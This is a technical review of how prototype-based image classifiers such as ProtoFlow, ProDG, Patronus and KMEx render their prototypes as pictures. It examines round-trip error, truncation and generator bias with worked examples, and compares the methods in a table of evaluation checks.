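A Gaussian's mean and its samples can look very different because, in high dimensions, nearly all samples lie far from the mean. The squared distance of a standard Gaussian sample from its mean is the sum of $d$ squared coordinates, each averaging 1. For $d = 3072$, the distance is therefore close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ standard deviations of one coordinate, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. The density at the mean is about $10^{667}$ times the density at a typical sample, but the region near the mean is so small that practically no sample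 falls in it. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical distance would be 388.

A mean is thus the most probable single point, but it is highly atypical. The codes of real images also lie far from it. Carmichael and colleagues plotted the distance from each encoded image to the nearest prototype mean, and the range was about 65 to 95 in both models. These distances can't be compared directly with 55, because DenseFlow has extra latent dimensions and ProtoFlow learns its variances. A picture of the mean shows a place where the classifier has had no images to classify. Li and colleagues added their penalty $R_1$ to keep prototypes out of such places, but ProtoFlow has no such term.

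A code at an unusual distance from the mean doesn't always decode to noise. The point halfway between two independent samples lies only about 39 units from the mean, yet the pictures changed smoothly when Carmichael and colleagues moved in a straight line between the codes of two photographs. How the flow behaves between its training codes evidently depends on training.

The plot may also help explain the noisy samples. The model without the consistency loss places its codes significantly closer to the means, but the overall size of the Gaussians' variances does not differ significantly between the two models. Samples from both models would then lie about equally far from the means, while the codes of real images lie farther out in the model with the loss. That model's samples would therefore lie closer to the means than the codes of real images do, in a region where the flow has learned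 nothing. Comparing the distances of samples and codes from the means within each model would test this, but the paper reports only one of the two.

The paper doesn't report a fully trained accuracy for the model without the consistency loss, so the published evidence doesn't show whether the model with it, whose samples people can understand, is less accurate. In a shorter experiment of 11 epochs, the researchers tested every combination of the loss terms. Adding the consistency loss lowered the accuracy in three of four cases, for example from 64.48 to 59.66 per cent, though full training could reverse that.

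### Truncated sampling

Carmichael and colleagues nevertheless illustrate their prototypes with the consistency-trained model, replacing its noisy samples with truncated ones. Truncation is a technique from generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators. It draws codes from a Gaussian with its tails cut off, which gives cleaner but less varied pictures. The paper's pictures of a ship, a frog and a cat use a truncation value of 1 standard deviation.

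Truncation does more than pick the best-looking samples of a distribution, because truncated samples lie in a separate, inner region that contains practically none of the distribution's probability. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, as is usual in image generators, an ordinary sample has a 68 per cent chance of meeting it in one coordinate, but the chance of meeting it in all 3,072 is $0.683^{3072}$, or about one in $10^{509}$. Truncated samples then lie about 30 units from the mean instead of 55. If the limit applies to the total distance, they lie closer still.

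The truncated samples therefore show the region around the mean. They look more plausible, but the noisy untruncated samples represent the prototype more faithfully, if a prototype is the distribution that the model uses to compute probabilities. The classifier does use the mean as the reference point for measuring distance, but ProtoFlow's samples were supposed to show what varies within a prototype and what stays the same, and truncated samples show much less variation than the prototype has.

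In the supplement, Carmichael and colleagues report that the effect depends heavily on the model. Samples for the pet photographs become noisy at a much tighter limit than samples for CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 the model with the consistency loss produces images that are more distorted at every limit. They also propose a second use for truncation, which seems sounder to me than the first.

One fixes the limit in advance rather than adjusting it until the pictures look convincing. The samples are then used to judge whether that neighbourhood of the latent space is meaningful to a person.

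### How exact the inverse is

The paper's title promises a prototype that looks "*exactly*" like the input, and the argument for flows rests on their exact inverse. DenseFlow, however, isn't a one-to-one map between images and codes. An ordinary flow is only as wide as the image, which limits what it can learn, so Grcić and colleagues add random numbers between its stages. If $z_i$ is the output of one stage and $e_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise, the next stage receives

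$$[\,z_i,\ \sigma \odot e_i + \mu\,],$$

where a network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the earlier stages. Running the flow backwards recovers both parts and throws the noise away. *Augmented Normalizing Flows* (2020) had already paired the image itself with random noise in this way. *SurVAE Flows* (2020) classifies such a step as a surjection, which means that several codes can lead to the same image.

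The inverse is therefore exact in one direction only. Encoding an image and decoding the result returns the same image, whatever the noise was, but decoding a prototype's mean and encoding the picture adds new noise, so the resulting code differs from the mean. In a simple example with two-number codes, the image determines the first number and the second is standard Gaussian noise. Prototypes at $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ then have identical pictures, although the classifier treats them as different. Encoding that picture gives $(1, e)$, where $e$ is the noise, and the average squared distance from either prototype is 5.

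This is again the round-trip error that an exact inverse was supposed to eliminate. Pure noise is of little use for separating classes, so the classifier probably doesn't rely on it much. But the added dimensions enter the Gaussian densities, and Carmichael and colleagues don't measure their influence. A flow built only from coupling layers like the one described earlier would not have this problem.

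The noise also affects predictions, because the same photograph gets a different code on every pass. ProtoFlow therefore averages over 100 passes at test time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and the other scores level off at about 25 passes and settle at about 100. Grcić and colleagues consider one pass enough to estimate a density, since results for a single image vary by only about 0.01 bits per dimension. But over a whole CIFAR-10 image, that adds up to about 31 bits, or a factor of about two billion in probability. Much of this variation presumably cancels when classes are compared, because they are all scored on the same code.

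The likelihoods aren't exact either. With added noise, the density of an image is an average over all the values the noise could have taken, and Grcić and colleagues compute a lower bound on the logarithm of that density.

### Part heatmaps and random images

ProtoFlow can also mark the parts of an image that match a prototype. It starts from the pixel-by-pixel average of all training images, pastes in one 4×4-pixel patch from the test image, and computes the density of the resulting image's code under the prototype. Repeating this for every patch gives a heatmap, which highlights a bird's beak in one example.

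The classifier never computes these densities. Carmichael and colleagues say the method is approximate and post hoc, like ProtoPNet's, because every latent value can depend on the whole image. A blurred average with one sharp patch is also unlike any photograph the flow was trained on, and the method ignores combinations of patches.

They tested the heatmaps with the relevance-ordering test that Gautam and colleagues used for ProtoVAE. The density under the prototype rose much faster with pixels ordered by relevance than with pixels in random order, so the heatmaps contain information about the prototype's response.

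Oddly, the starting image of random pixels in the same test already had a high density, and adding real pixels in random order quickly lowered it. Peters had hoped that generative models would give more insight into how a classifier treats unfamiliar inputs, but here a high density under a prototype does not prove that the input resembles anything the prototype represents.

Two features of the measure may contribute. First, it is the density of the code, without the determinant from the change-of-variables formula, so it isn't the density of the image. Second, a Gaussian's density is highest at the mean, where no real image has its code. A random image whose code lay 40 units from a mean would score far higher than a photograph at 70. A better check would compare the code's distance from the mean with the usual range for training images and reject codes that are too close or too far away.

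## Diffusion models as the source of prototype pictures

The decoders in the earlier models tend to produce blurry images, and many of ProtoFlow's samples are noise. Diffusion models, the technique behind most current image generators, produce sharp, realistic pictures, and researchers have begun to use them to render prototypes. But a generator that always produces realistic pictures can add details that the classifier doesn't use.

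### How a diffusion model draws

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ grows. A network called the denoiser receives $x_t$ and estimates $\varepsilon$, and training minimises the squared error of the estimate. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. In a text-to-image model, the denoiser also receives a text embedding, the list of numbers that a language model computes from a prompt.

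The denoiser was trained on real images, so each step makes the picture look more like them. The embedding influences which realistic picture is produced, and an unsuitable embedding usually gives the wrong object rather than a blurred image. The picture would probably look just as realistic even if the classifier it was meant to explain had random weights.

### Activation maximization and image priors

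Activation maximization starts from a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels so that a chosen unit of a network responds more strongly. To get a recognizable picture, researchers add a prior, a preference for realistic images. Li and colleagues objected to this outside influence in 2017, asking how anyone could trust such an explanation.

A small example shows the problem. Let an image be two numbers, let the unit's response be $n\cdot x$, and let $r$ be a typical realistic image. Maximising

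$$n\cdot x - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x-r\|^2 \qquad\text{gives}\qquad x = r + \frac{n}{\lambda}.$$

With $r = (0, 5)$, $n = (2, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the picture is $(2, 5)$. Its largest component is the 5, which has no effect on the unit. A stronger prior, with $\lambda = 10$, gives $(0.2, 5)$, in which the unit contributes only the 0.2.

The formula also suggests a test, because if the prior stays fixed while the network changes, any difference between the pictures must come from the network. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this kind. The prior was a generator trained to reconstruct photographs, and the researchers searched for the generator input whose picture most excited a unit. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of photographs and 1,000 altered ones. They altered the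 photographs by cutting them into quarters and rearranging them for one classifier, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the ordinary ones.

This is good evidence that a network's properties can be visible in pictures made with a strong prior, but it doesn't establish that every detail comes from the network. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may add the grass anyway, because lawn mowers usually stand on it. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited a unit and how recognizable the picture was.

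Later methods still rely on priors. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes the search as a sum of separate terms, one for the prior and one for the unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses a realistic starting image and several regularizers to visualize features inside diffusion models.

### ProDG: prototypes for a finished classifier

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., May 2026) is a prototype method that uses a diffusion generator as its prior. It explains an ordinary, already trained classifier without changing the classifier's predictions or using its training images. The method is intended for privacy-sensitive fields such as healthcare, where the original data may be inaccessible.

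The last feature layer of such a classifier outputs a coarse grid of vectors, each with one number per channel. The classifier averages these vectors before applying its class weights. A ProDG prototype is a channel, so it is a direction in feature space rather than a point to which the classifier measures distance.

One channel usually responds to a mixture of visual features. ProDG therefore rotates the feature vectors with an orthogonal matrix $U$, so that each new channel responds to something more specific. The measure of success is purity, which Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, had introduced for a method that illustrates channels with training images. For an image and a channel $c$, one finds the grid position where the channel is most active and divides its value there by the length of the whole vector:

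$$\mathrm{purity} = \frac{Z_c}{\|Z\|}.$$

The vector $(3, 4)$, for example, has a purity of $4/5 = 0.8$ in its second channel. A rotation can turn it into $(0, 5)$, which raises the purity to 1. If a class has weights of 2 and 1 on the old channels, the same rotation turns them into 1 and 2, and the score remains 10. Rotating the weights cancels the rotation of the vector, so the score stays the same for every image.

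Purity doesn't measure how strongly a channel responds. The vector $(0.01, 0.1)$ has a purity of 0.995 for its second channel, while $(3, 10)$ has only 0.958, although the channel's activation is 100 times stronger. A very pure picture may therefore excite its channel only weakly, and in this respect ProDG differs from activation maximization.

### Optimizing the prompts

The pictures come from FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image generator whose weights also stay fixed. ProDG learns a text embedding for each channel. It first generates images from the names of the classifier's classes, then starts each channel with the embedding of the name, such as "tortoise", whose image has the highest purity for that channel.

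During training, ProDG then adds a learned offset and random noise to this embedding. The larger part of the embedding has 512 rows of 4,096 numbers, so a full offset would need about 2.1 million numbers per channel. ProDG instead builds the offset as the product of two smaller matrices, which together have about 590,000 numbers.

Two steps alternate. With the prompts fixed, the first changes $U$ to raise the average purity of the generated images. With $U$ fixed, the second changes the prompts to minimise

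$$L = -\,\text{average purity} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reg}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{div}}.$$

The published formula has the opposite sign for purity, which would reward impure images and is presumably a misprint. $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises large offsets, which keeps the embeddings close to the class names. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the similarity between the classifier's features for two images of the same channel, so lowering it makes the images more varied. Training takes 15,000 iterations, and the first 1,500 change only $U$.

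To explain its prediction for a photograph, ProDG computes each channel's average activation, sets negative averages to zero, and multiplies each result by the channel's weight for the predicted class. It then selects the channels with the largest products, which excludes any effect a channel has through a negative average. FLUX generates images for the selected channels.

A heatmap marks the part of each generated image that is relevant to the channel. At every grid position, ProDG multiplies the purity by the channel's activation divided by its maximum in that image. If the activation is 4, the vector's length is 5 and the maximum activation is 8, the value is $(4/5) \times (4/8) = 0.4$. ProDG enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image, applies a threshold of 80 per cent and draws a box around the largest connected region. The activation divided by its maximum always reaches 1 somewhere,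 even if the channel barely responds to the image, so a box isn't evidence of a strong response.

### What the results measure

Borycki and colleagues tested ProDG on several classifiers, mainly against EPIC and InfoDisent, a 2024 method that replaces the classifier's final part. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Dataset | Classifier | Original, EPIC and ProDG | InfoDisent |
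|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 66.6 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | Swin-S | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Bird photographs | ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| Bird photographs | ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Bird photographs | DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 80.6 |

The third column has one figure per row because the rotation cancels out. The paper describes this as a mathematical guarantee of "absolute faithfulness to the classifier's original predictions". The method does preserve the predictions, but it would also preserve them with a randomly chosen rotation and any pictures.

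The paper measures variety with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference between images. Images of the same channel differed by 0.61 to 0.64 on average, so the method doesn't keep producing the same image. However, FLUX starts each image from fresh noise, so it would produce some variety even without the classifier. The method optimizes purity, but the paper doesn't report purity values for the finished images.

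In a user study, participants saw two explanations of a photograph and chose the one that matched it better. One explanation used the names of strongly activated classes as its starting prompt, and the other used random class names. For ImageNet, participants chose the first in 73 per cent of cases. The paper lists 57 per cent for EPIC and 59 per cent for InfoDisent, but neither method uses prompts, so those participants must have had a somewhat different task.

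Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, ahead of InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. According to the paper's text, ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. This can't be right, because the test applies the same threshold to every difference in average rank, and ProDG's difference from EPIC is the larger one. Participants also couldn't see what the classifier computes, so they could judge whether the pictures were plausible but hardly whether they were faithful.

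### Classifier or generator?

Li and colleagues' objection applies fully to ProDG. FLUX was trained separately from the classifier, each prompt starts from a class name, and a penalty keeps the prompt close to that name. If a channel's picture shows a whole tortoise, most of the picture may come from the word "tortoise", even if the channel responds only to a pattern on the shell.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment that removed parts of the loss. Without the purity term, the pictures drifted away from the concept, so the classifier does influence them. The pictures also matched their concepts poorly without the penalty on large offsets, so purity alone was evidently not enough to produce sensible pictures, and closeness to the class names was also needed. The paper shows examples of both effects but gives no measurements.

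Borycki and colleagues didn't run ProDG on a classifier with random weights, or on classifiers trained on altered images as Nguyen and colleagues had done. They could also have compared the final purity of pictures started from suitable names with that of pictures started from random names. If both were equally pure, very different pictures could illustrate the same channel, and the prompt would determine which one ProDG produced.

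The ProDG paper acknowledges a "generative prior bias", meaning that FLUX may fail to draw concepts foreign to it. Specialised fields would need their own generators. This weakens the case for using ProDG in healthcare, because someone would have to train a generator on medical images. The classifier's training data could stay private, but the method would still depend on similar data from elsewhere.

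### Measuring the classifier's response

A defender of generated pictures can argue that their origin doesn't matter, because anyone can feed a picture to the classifier and measure the response. If the channel responds strongly, that is a fact about the classifier, whether the picture came from FLUX or a camera. ProDG measures the response throughout training by computing purity from the classifier's own features, and GdVAE's re-encoding check works similarly.

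A unit's response to a whole picture doesn't show which detail caused it. To find out whether the grass matters to a "lawn mower" unit, one could generate the same mower on concrete and compare the two responses. A strong response also doesn't show that the picture is typical of what excites the unit, because the optimizer searched for a picture that would produce a strong response.

The response should also be compared with a baseline, such as the response to images generated from the class name alone. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) optimize the words of a prompt for Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image generator, so that its images activate a chosen unit or class. They tested 15 classes whose annotated features belonged to the object and 15 whose features were incidental, such as the background. They generated 100 images per class and scored how well the images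 activated it. In the first group, the optimized prompts scored 87.9 and the class name alone scored 86.4. In the second group, the scores were 63.0 and 43.1, respectively.

A picture of a tiger that excites the "tiger" class is therefore weak evidence that the optimization found anything, because prompting with the word "tiger" would have produced a picture that excites the class almost as much. The gain in the second group is more informative, though the scores varied widely between classes.

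Carnemolla and colleagues also started some prompts from misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and report that DEXTER still recovered the features relevant to the class. ProDG could be tested the same way. In another check, they added the most prominent visual cue from each of DEXTER's written explanations to the prompt, and the classifier's response rose. This is better evidence that the classifier responds to a particular feature than a high score for a finished picture.

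### Patronus: prototypes inside the generator

The objection is much weaker if the generator is the model being explained. In *Patronus*, Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli (2025) built a diffusion model with its own prototypes. It has no classes, so it is not a classifier.

A small encoder divides an image into overlapping patches and turns each into a vector. For face photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, the patches measure 14 by 14 pixels and the model has 100 prototypes. As in ProtoPNet, the model finds the patch closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance into a similarity score. The 100 scores form a vector $s$, which the denoiser receives at every step along with the noisy image. A single loss trains the encoder, the prototypes and the denoiser together:

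$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, s)\|^2$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The prototypes therefore come to represent whatever helps the denoiser to reconstruct images.

To visualize a prototype, Weng and colleagues take an image, compute its score for each prototype, and raise the chosen prototype's score to the highest plausible value, leaving the other 99 unchanged. They generate a new image from the changed scores and show the patch that now matches the prototype best. They can also recover the original image's starting noise and generate the new image from it without adding randomness, so that the two images differ only because of the changed score. Raising the score of one prototype adds curly hair to the image, and raising that of another adds a white collar.

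The behaviour to be explained is drawing realistic faces, so the realism of these pictures is part of that behaviour rather than an outside preference. But people still name the prototypes. The researchers called one "heavy eye make-up", though its score also predicts rosy cheeks and the absence of glasses. Age and gender are harder to find in any single prototype, and images generated from the same scores sometimes change from female to male.

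In the appendix, Weng and colleagues encode the generated images again. Raising a prototype's score in the input raised its score in the resulting image by about 0.35 on average, while the other scores hardly changed. Two prototypes were exceptions, and their pictures showed little recognizable content. The control therefore works in the right direction, but the researchers don't report how large an increase they requested, so one can't tell how closely the images followed the request.

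### Hair colour and smiles

Weng and colleagues tested whether Patronus can reveal an unwanted correlation by selecting photographs from CelebA so that everyone with blond or brown hair was smiling and nobody with black hair was. After they trained the model on this set, raising the activation of a black-hair prototype made smiles disappear, and raising that of a blond-hair prototype made them appear. The appendix shows the effect for both men and women.

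The smile changed even though the score of the "smile" prototype stayed the same. The denoiser had evidently learned to infer the expression from the hair colour, and this inference overrode the score.

This experiment shows that a rendered change can expose a dependence inside the model. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and an unknown correlation would be harder to notice. The scores showed little sign of the dependence, as the rank correlation between the smile prototype and the six prototypes most closely related to hair colour ranged only from −0.01 to 0.19.

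The usual picture of the prototype, a 14-by-14 patch of black hair, wouldn't show the problem either, because the missing smile is elsewhere in the face. A viewer has to compare the whole image before and after the change.

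## Rendered prototypes compared with nearest training images

The simplest alternative to a decoder or an image generator is to show a real training image. This image contains no details invented by a generator, but the viewer still needs to know how closely it corresponds to the prototype and which details matter.

The round-trip error puts the different kinds of picture on one scale. For any picture $x$ that someone shows for a prototype $p$, one can encode the picture and compute

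$$e = \|f(x) - p\|.$$

For a decoded prototype, $x = g(p)$. The formula works just as well for a training photograph.

### What each kind of picture guarantees

After projection, $e$ is exactly zero, because ProtoPNet has overwritten the prototype with the code of the image it displays. It stays zero until someone trains the encoder further. But a zero only means that the displayed image has the same code as the prototype, and many other images may share that code. Suppose an encoder adds up two pixel values. The images (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) then all have the code 4. A viewer who sees only (3, 1) may conclude that the classifier responds to a bright pixel on the left, although it can't distinguish the three images.

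Showing several images helps because the three together suggest that only the sum matters. Carmichael and colleagues mention a design by Ma and colleagues that treats each prototype as a ball in latent space and displays every training image whose code lies inside that ball.

When a prototype stands for part of an image, the guarantee is only that the photograph has the prototype's code at one grid position. That code can depend on the whole photograph, so the crop shown to the viewer may not produce the same code when encoded alone.

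A training image can also be uninformative. When Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on sketches for the ProtoVAE paper, one uninformative training image represented five of the ten "lion" prototypes, and another represented the other five. The three prototypes closest to a sketch of an apple all belonged to the "lion" class.

Such duplicates may be common. Gautam and colleagues (2023) found that 61 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes on MNIST were never the most similar prototype to any training image. Right after projection, a prototype is at distance zero from the image that supplied its code, so another prototype can tie with it only by having the same code. If they measured this right after projection, only about 20 of the 50 prototypes were distinct.

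One can also display the nearest training image without moving the prototype. The error $e$ is then the distance from the prototype to the nearest training code. Li and colleagues penalised the square of this distance with $R_1$. Computing $e$ takes one search through the training codes.

A decoder guarantees nothing about $e$. Whether a given error is serious depends on how far apart the prototypes are. Let $D$ be the distance from $p$ to the closest other prototype $q$, and let $c$ be the code of the decoded picture. By the triangle inequality,

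$$\|c - q\| \ge D - e,$$

which is larger than $e$ whenever $e < D/2$. The picture then still lies closer to its own prototype than to any other. In a classifier that simply picks the nearest prototype, the picture therefore gets its prototype's class. With learned weights it may not.

An exact inverse makes $e$ zero for every prototype, though this no longer holds with ProtoFlow's added noise. The picture can still be unreadable, as Peters's prototypes were. Carmichael and colleagues report that pictures along the path between two codes in Peters's network were also very noisy. Projection avoids this because the prototype is then rendered as a training image, but it requires moving the prototype.

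### A decoder that nearly ignores one dimension

In the following example the classifier uses a two-dimensional code and the decoder hardly draws the second dimension. Let an image consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for a top and −1 for trousers. The second is a faint mark at the neck, 0.1 for a shirt and −0.1 for a T-shirt. The encoder amplifies the mark because it separates two classes, while the decoder almost leaves it out:

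$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\ 10\,x_2), \qquad g(a, b) = (a,\ 0.01\,b).$$

"Shirt" has a prototype at $(1, 1)$ and "T-shirt" has one at $(1, -1)$. The score of each class is minus the squared distance from the image's code to the class's prototype. A real shirt, $(1, 0.1)$, has the code $(1, 1)$, so its squared distances are 0 and 4, and the classifier gives "shirt" a probability of 98 per cent.

The two prototypes decode to $(1, 0.01)$ and $(1, -0.01)$. The images differ by only 0.02, in the second coordinate, whereas tops and trousers differ by 2. A viewer would see the same garment twice, although one prototype counts as evidence for "shirt" and the other for "T-shirt".

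Encoding the first picture again gives

$$f(g(1, 1)) = f(1, 0.01) = (1, 0.1), \qquad e = 0.9,$$

and the error for the other prototype is the same. The prototypes are 2 apart, so the pictures stay just within the limit of $D/2 = 1$. But the squared distances from the first picture's code are now 0.81 and 1.21, and the classifier gives "shirt" a probability of only 60 per cent. The picture of the "shirt" prototype is nearly undecided between the two classes.

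The reconstruction error barely reveals the problem. The decoder turns a real shirt into $(1, 0.01)$, a squared error of 0.0081, or 0.8 per cent of the image's total squared size of 1.01. Averaging over the dataset can make the problem even harder to detect. If only one garment in 20 is a shirt or a T-shirt and the others have no mark, the average error drops to 0.0004, while the round-trip error of these two prototypes is still 0.9.

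A real shirt shown as the nearest training image would have a round-trip error of zero, as would a prototype rendered with the exact inverse, $f^{-1}(a, b) = (a, 0.1\,b)$, which gives the same picture, $(1, 0.1)$. Both show the mark at its full strength, which is only a tenth of the strength of the garment's outline, so a viewer could easily overlook it. Because the classifier depends on this faint detail, even a perfectly accurate picture needs a supplement, such as an enlarged image of the difference between the two prototypes.

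### KMEx and its nearest images

Gautam and colleagues returned to real images in the 2023 study, a year after arguing for decoded ones. Their method, KMEx (K-Means Explainer), turns a trained black-box classifier into a prototype classifier without retraining the encoder. It encodes the training images, runs k-means separately on the codes of each class, and uses the cluster means as prototypes. It then discards the original final layer and assigns each new image the class of the nearest prototype.

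The model has no class weights, so closeness to a prototype can't count for the wrong class as it did in the network of García-Cuesta and colleagues. The nearest prototype decides each prediction, so one picture is enough to explain it. Because this is a new model, its predictions can differ from the original network's, but its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original's on all seven datasets. On photographs of 200 bird species it scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 78.6 for the original.

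KMEx has no decoder and doesn't use projection. Each prototype stays at the mean of its cluster, and the user sees the training image whose code is closest. Gautam and colleagues justify this approximation by noting that k-means is unlikely to put a prototype outside the data.

That is true of the cluster as a whole, but the nearest image may still be far from the mean. If the codes in a cluster of 1,000 images spread equally in all 512 latent dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical code lies about 23 units from the mean and the nearest lies about 20 units away. The displayed image would then represent the prototype hardly better than a random member of the cluster. If the codes varied in only ten directions, the distances would be about 3.1 and 1.2, and the nearest image would be much better than a random one. Trained networks are probably closer to the second case,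 but the study doesn't report the distances.

Real images also have the practical advantage of coming with annotations. Every face in CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, such as glasses or a beard. Gautam and colleagues represented each prototype by its nearest photograph and counted how many attributes the whole set captured. ProtoPNet captured at most 32 attributes, however many prototypes it had, whereas the KMEx models captured more as the number of prototypes grew. A person or another classifier would have to label decoded faces before their attributes could be counted.

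In a version of KMEx that compares patches, some bird prototypes turned out to be pieces of background, from which the researchers concluded that the network had learned to use background cues. A decoder that averages varied backgrounds into a blur could have hidden this. With a whole photograph, a viewer may make the opposite mistake and take the background for evidence when the classifier ignores it.

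### Does dropping projection improve accuracy?

In the ProtoVAE paper, Gautam and colleagues attributed ProtoPNet's low accuracy (67.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 84.6 for ProtoVAE) to projection. They argued that the training data contain too few images that represent a class well, so requiring each prototype to coincide with a training image creates a bottleneck.

In the ProtoFlow paper's table for the same dataset, however, ProtoPNet has 84.9 per cent and ProtoVAE 84.6. Carmichael and colleagues took the first figure from the KMEx study and the second from the ProtoVAE paper, so the two models in their table had different encoders and different training. The two original studies reported these percentages on CIFAR-10:

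| Model | ProtoVAE paper (2022) | KMEx study (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 67.8 | 84.9 |
| ProtoVAE | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| KMEx | – | 85.3 |

In the 2022 study, all three models used a small encoder with four convolutional layers. In the 2023 study, ProtoPNet and the black box used ResNet-34, a much deeper network pretrained on ImageNet. The later ProtoPNet also trained longer, for 35 epochs of main training instead of 21 epochs in total, and had five prototypes per class instead of ten. Neither study varied these settings one at a time, but the encoder is the most likely main cause.

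ProtoVAE's figure is lower in the second column (83.0 per cent, down from 84.6) and the difference must come from settings other than the encoder, such as the number of prototypes, the loss weights and the image augmentation. The main text of the KMEx study lists ResNet-34 for every model, but according to an appendix, ProtoVAE kept its original small encoder on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets because it failed to converge on some datasets with a larger one.

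The later figure undermines the explanation in the ProtoVAE paper. Both studies used the same CIFAR-10 training images, so a lack of good representatives among them can't by itself explain a score of 67.8 per cent. The small encoder may have placed the images so that few of their codes made good prototypes. If so, the encoder and the projection together limited the score.

With ResNet-34, ProtoPNet was 0.7 points less accurate than the black box on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points less accurate on STL-10. It was more accurate on SVHN, at 94.4 per cent against 92.6, and on the QuickDraw sketches. These results don't fit a general claim that projection reduces accuracy.

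None of these comparisons isolates the effect of projection, because ProtoPNet also differs from the black box in its prototype layer and loss. Projection's effect on a similarity score depends on how far it moves the prototype. An image at distance 1 from a prototype has a similarity of 0.69. If projection moves the prototype by 0.1, the new distance lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the similarity between 0.80 and 0.60. If it moves the prototype by 1, the similarity could be anywhere from 0.22 to 9.2. Measuring accuracy just before and just after each projection would show how much projection lowers it, and so would replacing the cluster means in KMEx with the codes of their nearest images. The two papers report neither test.

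### Decoded and real pictures side by side

A fair comparison would use one trained model and show some people its rendered prototypes and others the training images nearest to those same prototypes. Both groups would then predict how the model classifies new images, including images with one detail changed. The kind of picture that leads to more correct predictions is better.

The ProtoVAE paper includes four examples of decoded prototypes beside training images, but these don't amount to such a test. In the KMEx study, Gautam and colleagues showed the training images nearest to ProtoVAE's STL-10 prototypes instead of the decoded prototypes, to treat all models alike.

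For ProtoFlow, Carmichael and colleagues rendered the mean of a bird prototype, outlined a bird-like figure in it, and hand-picked CIFAR-10 photographs that resembled the figure. This helps a reader see the bird, but because people chose the photographs by appearance, it can't show that they are close to the prototype according to the model. The supplement includes the photographs to which the model assigns the highest likelihood for each flower class, but it doesn't pair them with rendered prototypes.

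The user study in the ProDG paper comes closer, because participants compared generated pictures with EPIC's real ones. However, ProDG uses generated images to help find its own channels, so the two methods weren't illustrating the same prototypes.

Broader evaluations may not cover rendered prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, PIPNet and ProtoPool, a variant in which classes share prototypes. None of the three has a decoder to render its prototypes. The paper also cites earlier findings that confirmation bias makes it hard for users to guess whether a model's prediction is correct. This is a good reason to score people's predictions instead of asking which explanation they prefer.

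Even if real images did better in such a test, privacy rules can make them unavailable. Borycki and colleagues designed ProDG for that case. Where the data are available, a user could compute the error $e$ for both the rendered picture and the nearest training image. If the rendered picture had a much smaller error, it would show the prototype's code more accurately, while a larger error would be a reason to prefer the training image.

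### Four checks on the models

Round-trip error measures only how well a picture matches its code. A second check is whether each picture looks like the class assigned to its prototype. Coverage is a property of the whole set of prototypes. An intervention changes an image in a chosen way to test whether the classifier responds as one would expect from the picture.

In the table, "failed" marks a published result unfavorable to the model, and "untested" means that the model's papers report no such measurement, even if the researchers judged some pictures by eye. ProtoPNet and KMEx, which show real images, are included for comparison. A prototype is unused if no training image is more similar to it than to every other prototype.

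| Model | Round-trip error | Visual and assigned class | Coverage | Response to intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder of Li and colleagues | Untested | Tested: 14 of 15 agree | Untested | Untested |
| Network of García-Cuesta and colleagues | Untested | Failed: a clear 0 counts for "others" | Untested | Untested |
| ProtoVAE | Untested | Untested | Failed: mostly abstract shapes for odd and even digits | Untested, except for relevance maps |
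| Glaucoma model of Singh and colleagues | Not needed: the classifier uses the picture itself | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| PanVAE | Untested | Untested | Tested: mixed results | Untested |
| ProtoGMVAE | Untested | Untested | Tested: better than ProtoVAE and PanVAE | Untested |
| GdVAE | Tested on counterfactuals, through class probabilities | Untested | Untested | Tested for whole pictures, not for single details |
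| ProtoFlow | Untested: added noise keeps it above zero | Failed with consistency loss: samples look like noise | Failed: many redundant prototypes | Untested, except for heatmaps |
| ProDG | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| ProtoPNet | Zero after projection | Untested | Failed: 61 per cent unused on MNIST | Untested, except for relevance maps |
| KMEx | Untested | Untested | Tested: no unused prototypes | Untested, except for relevance maps |
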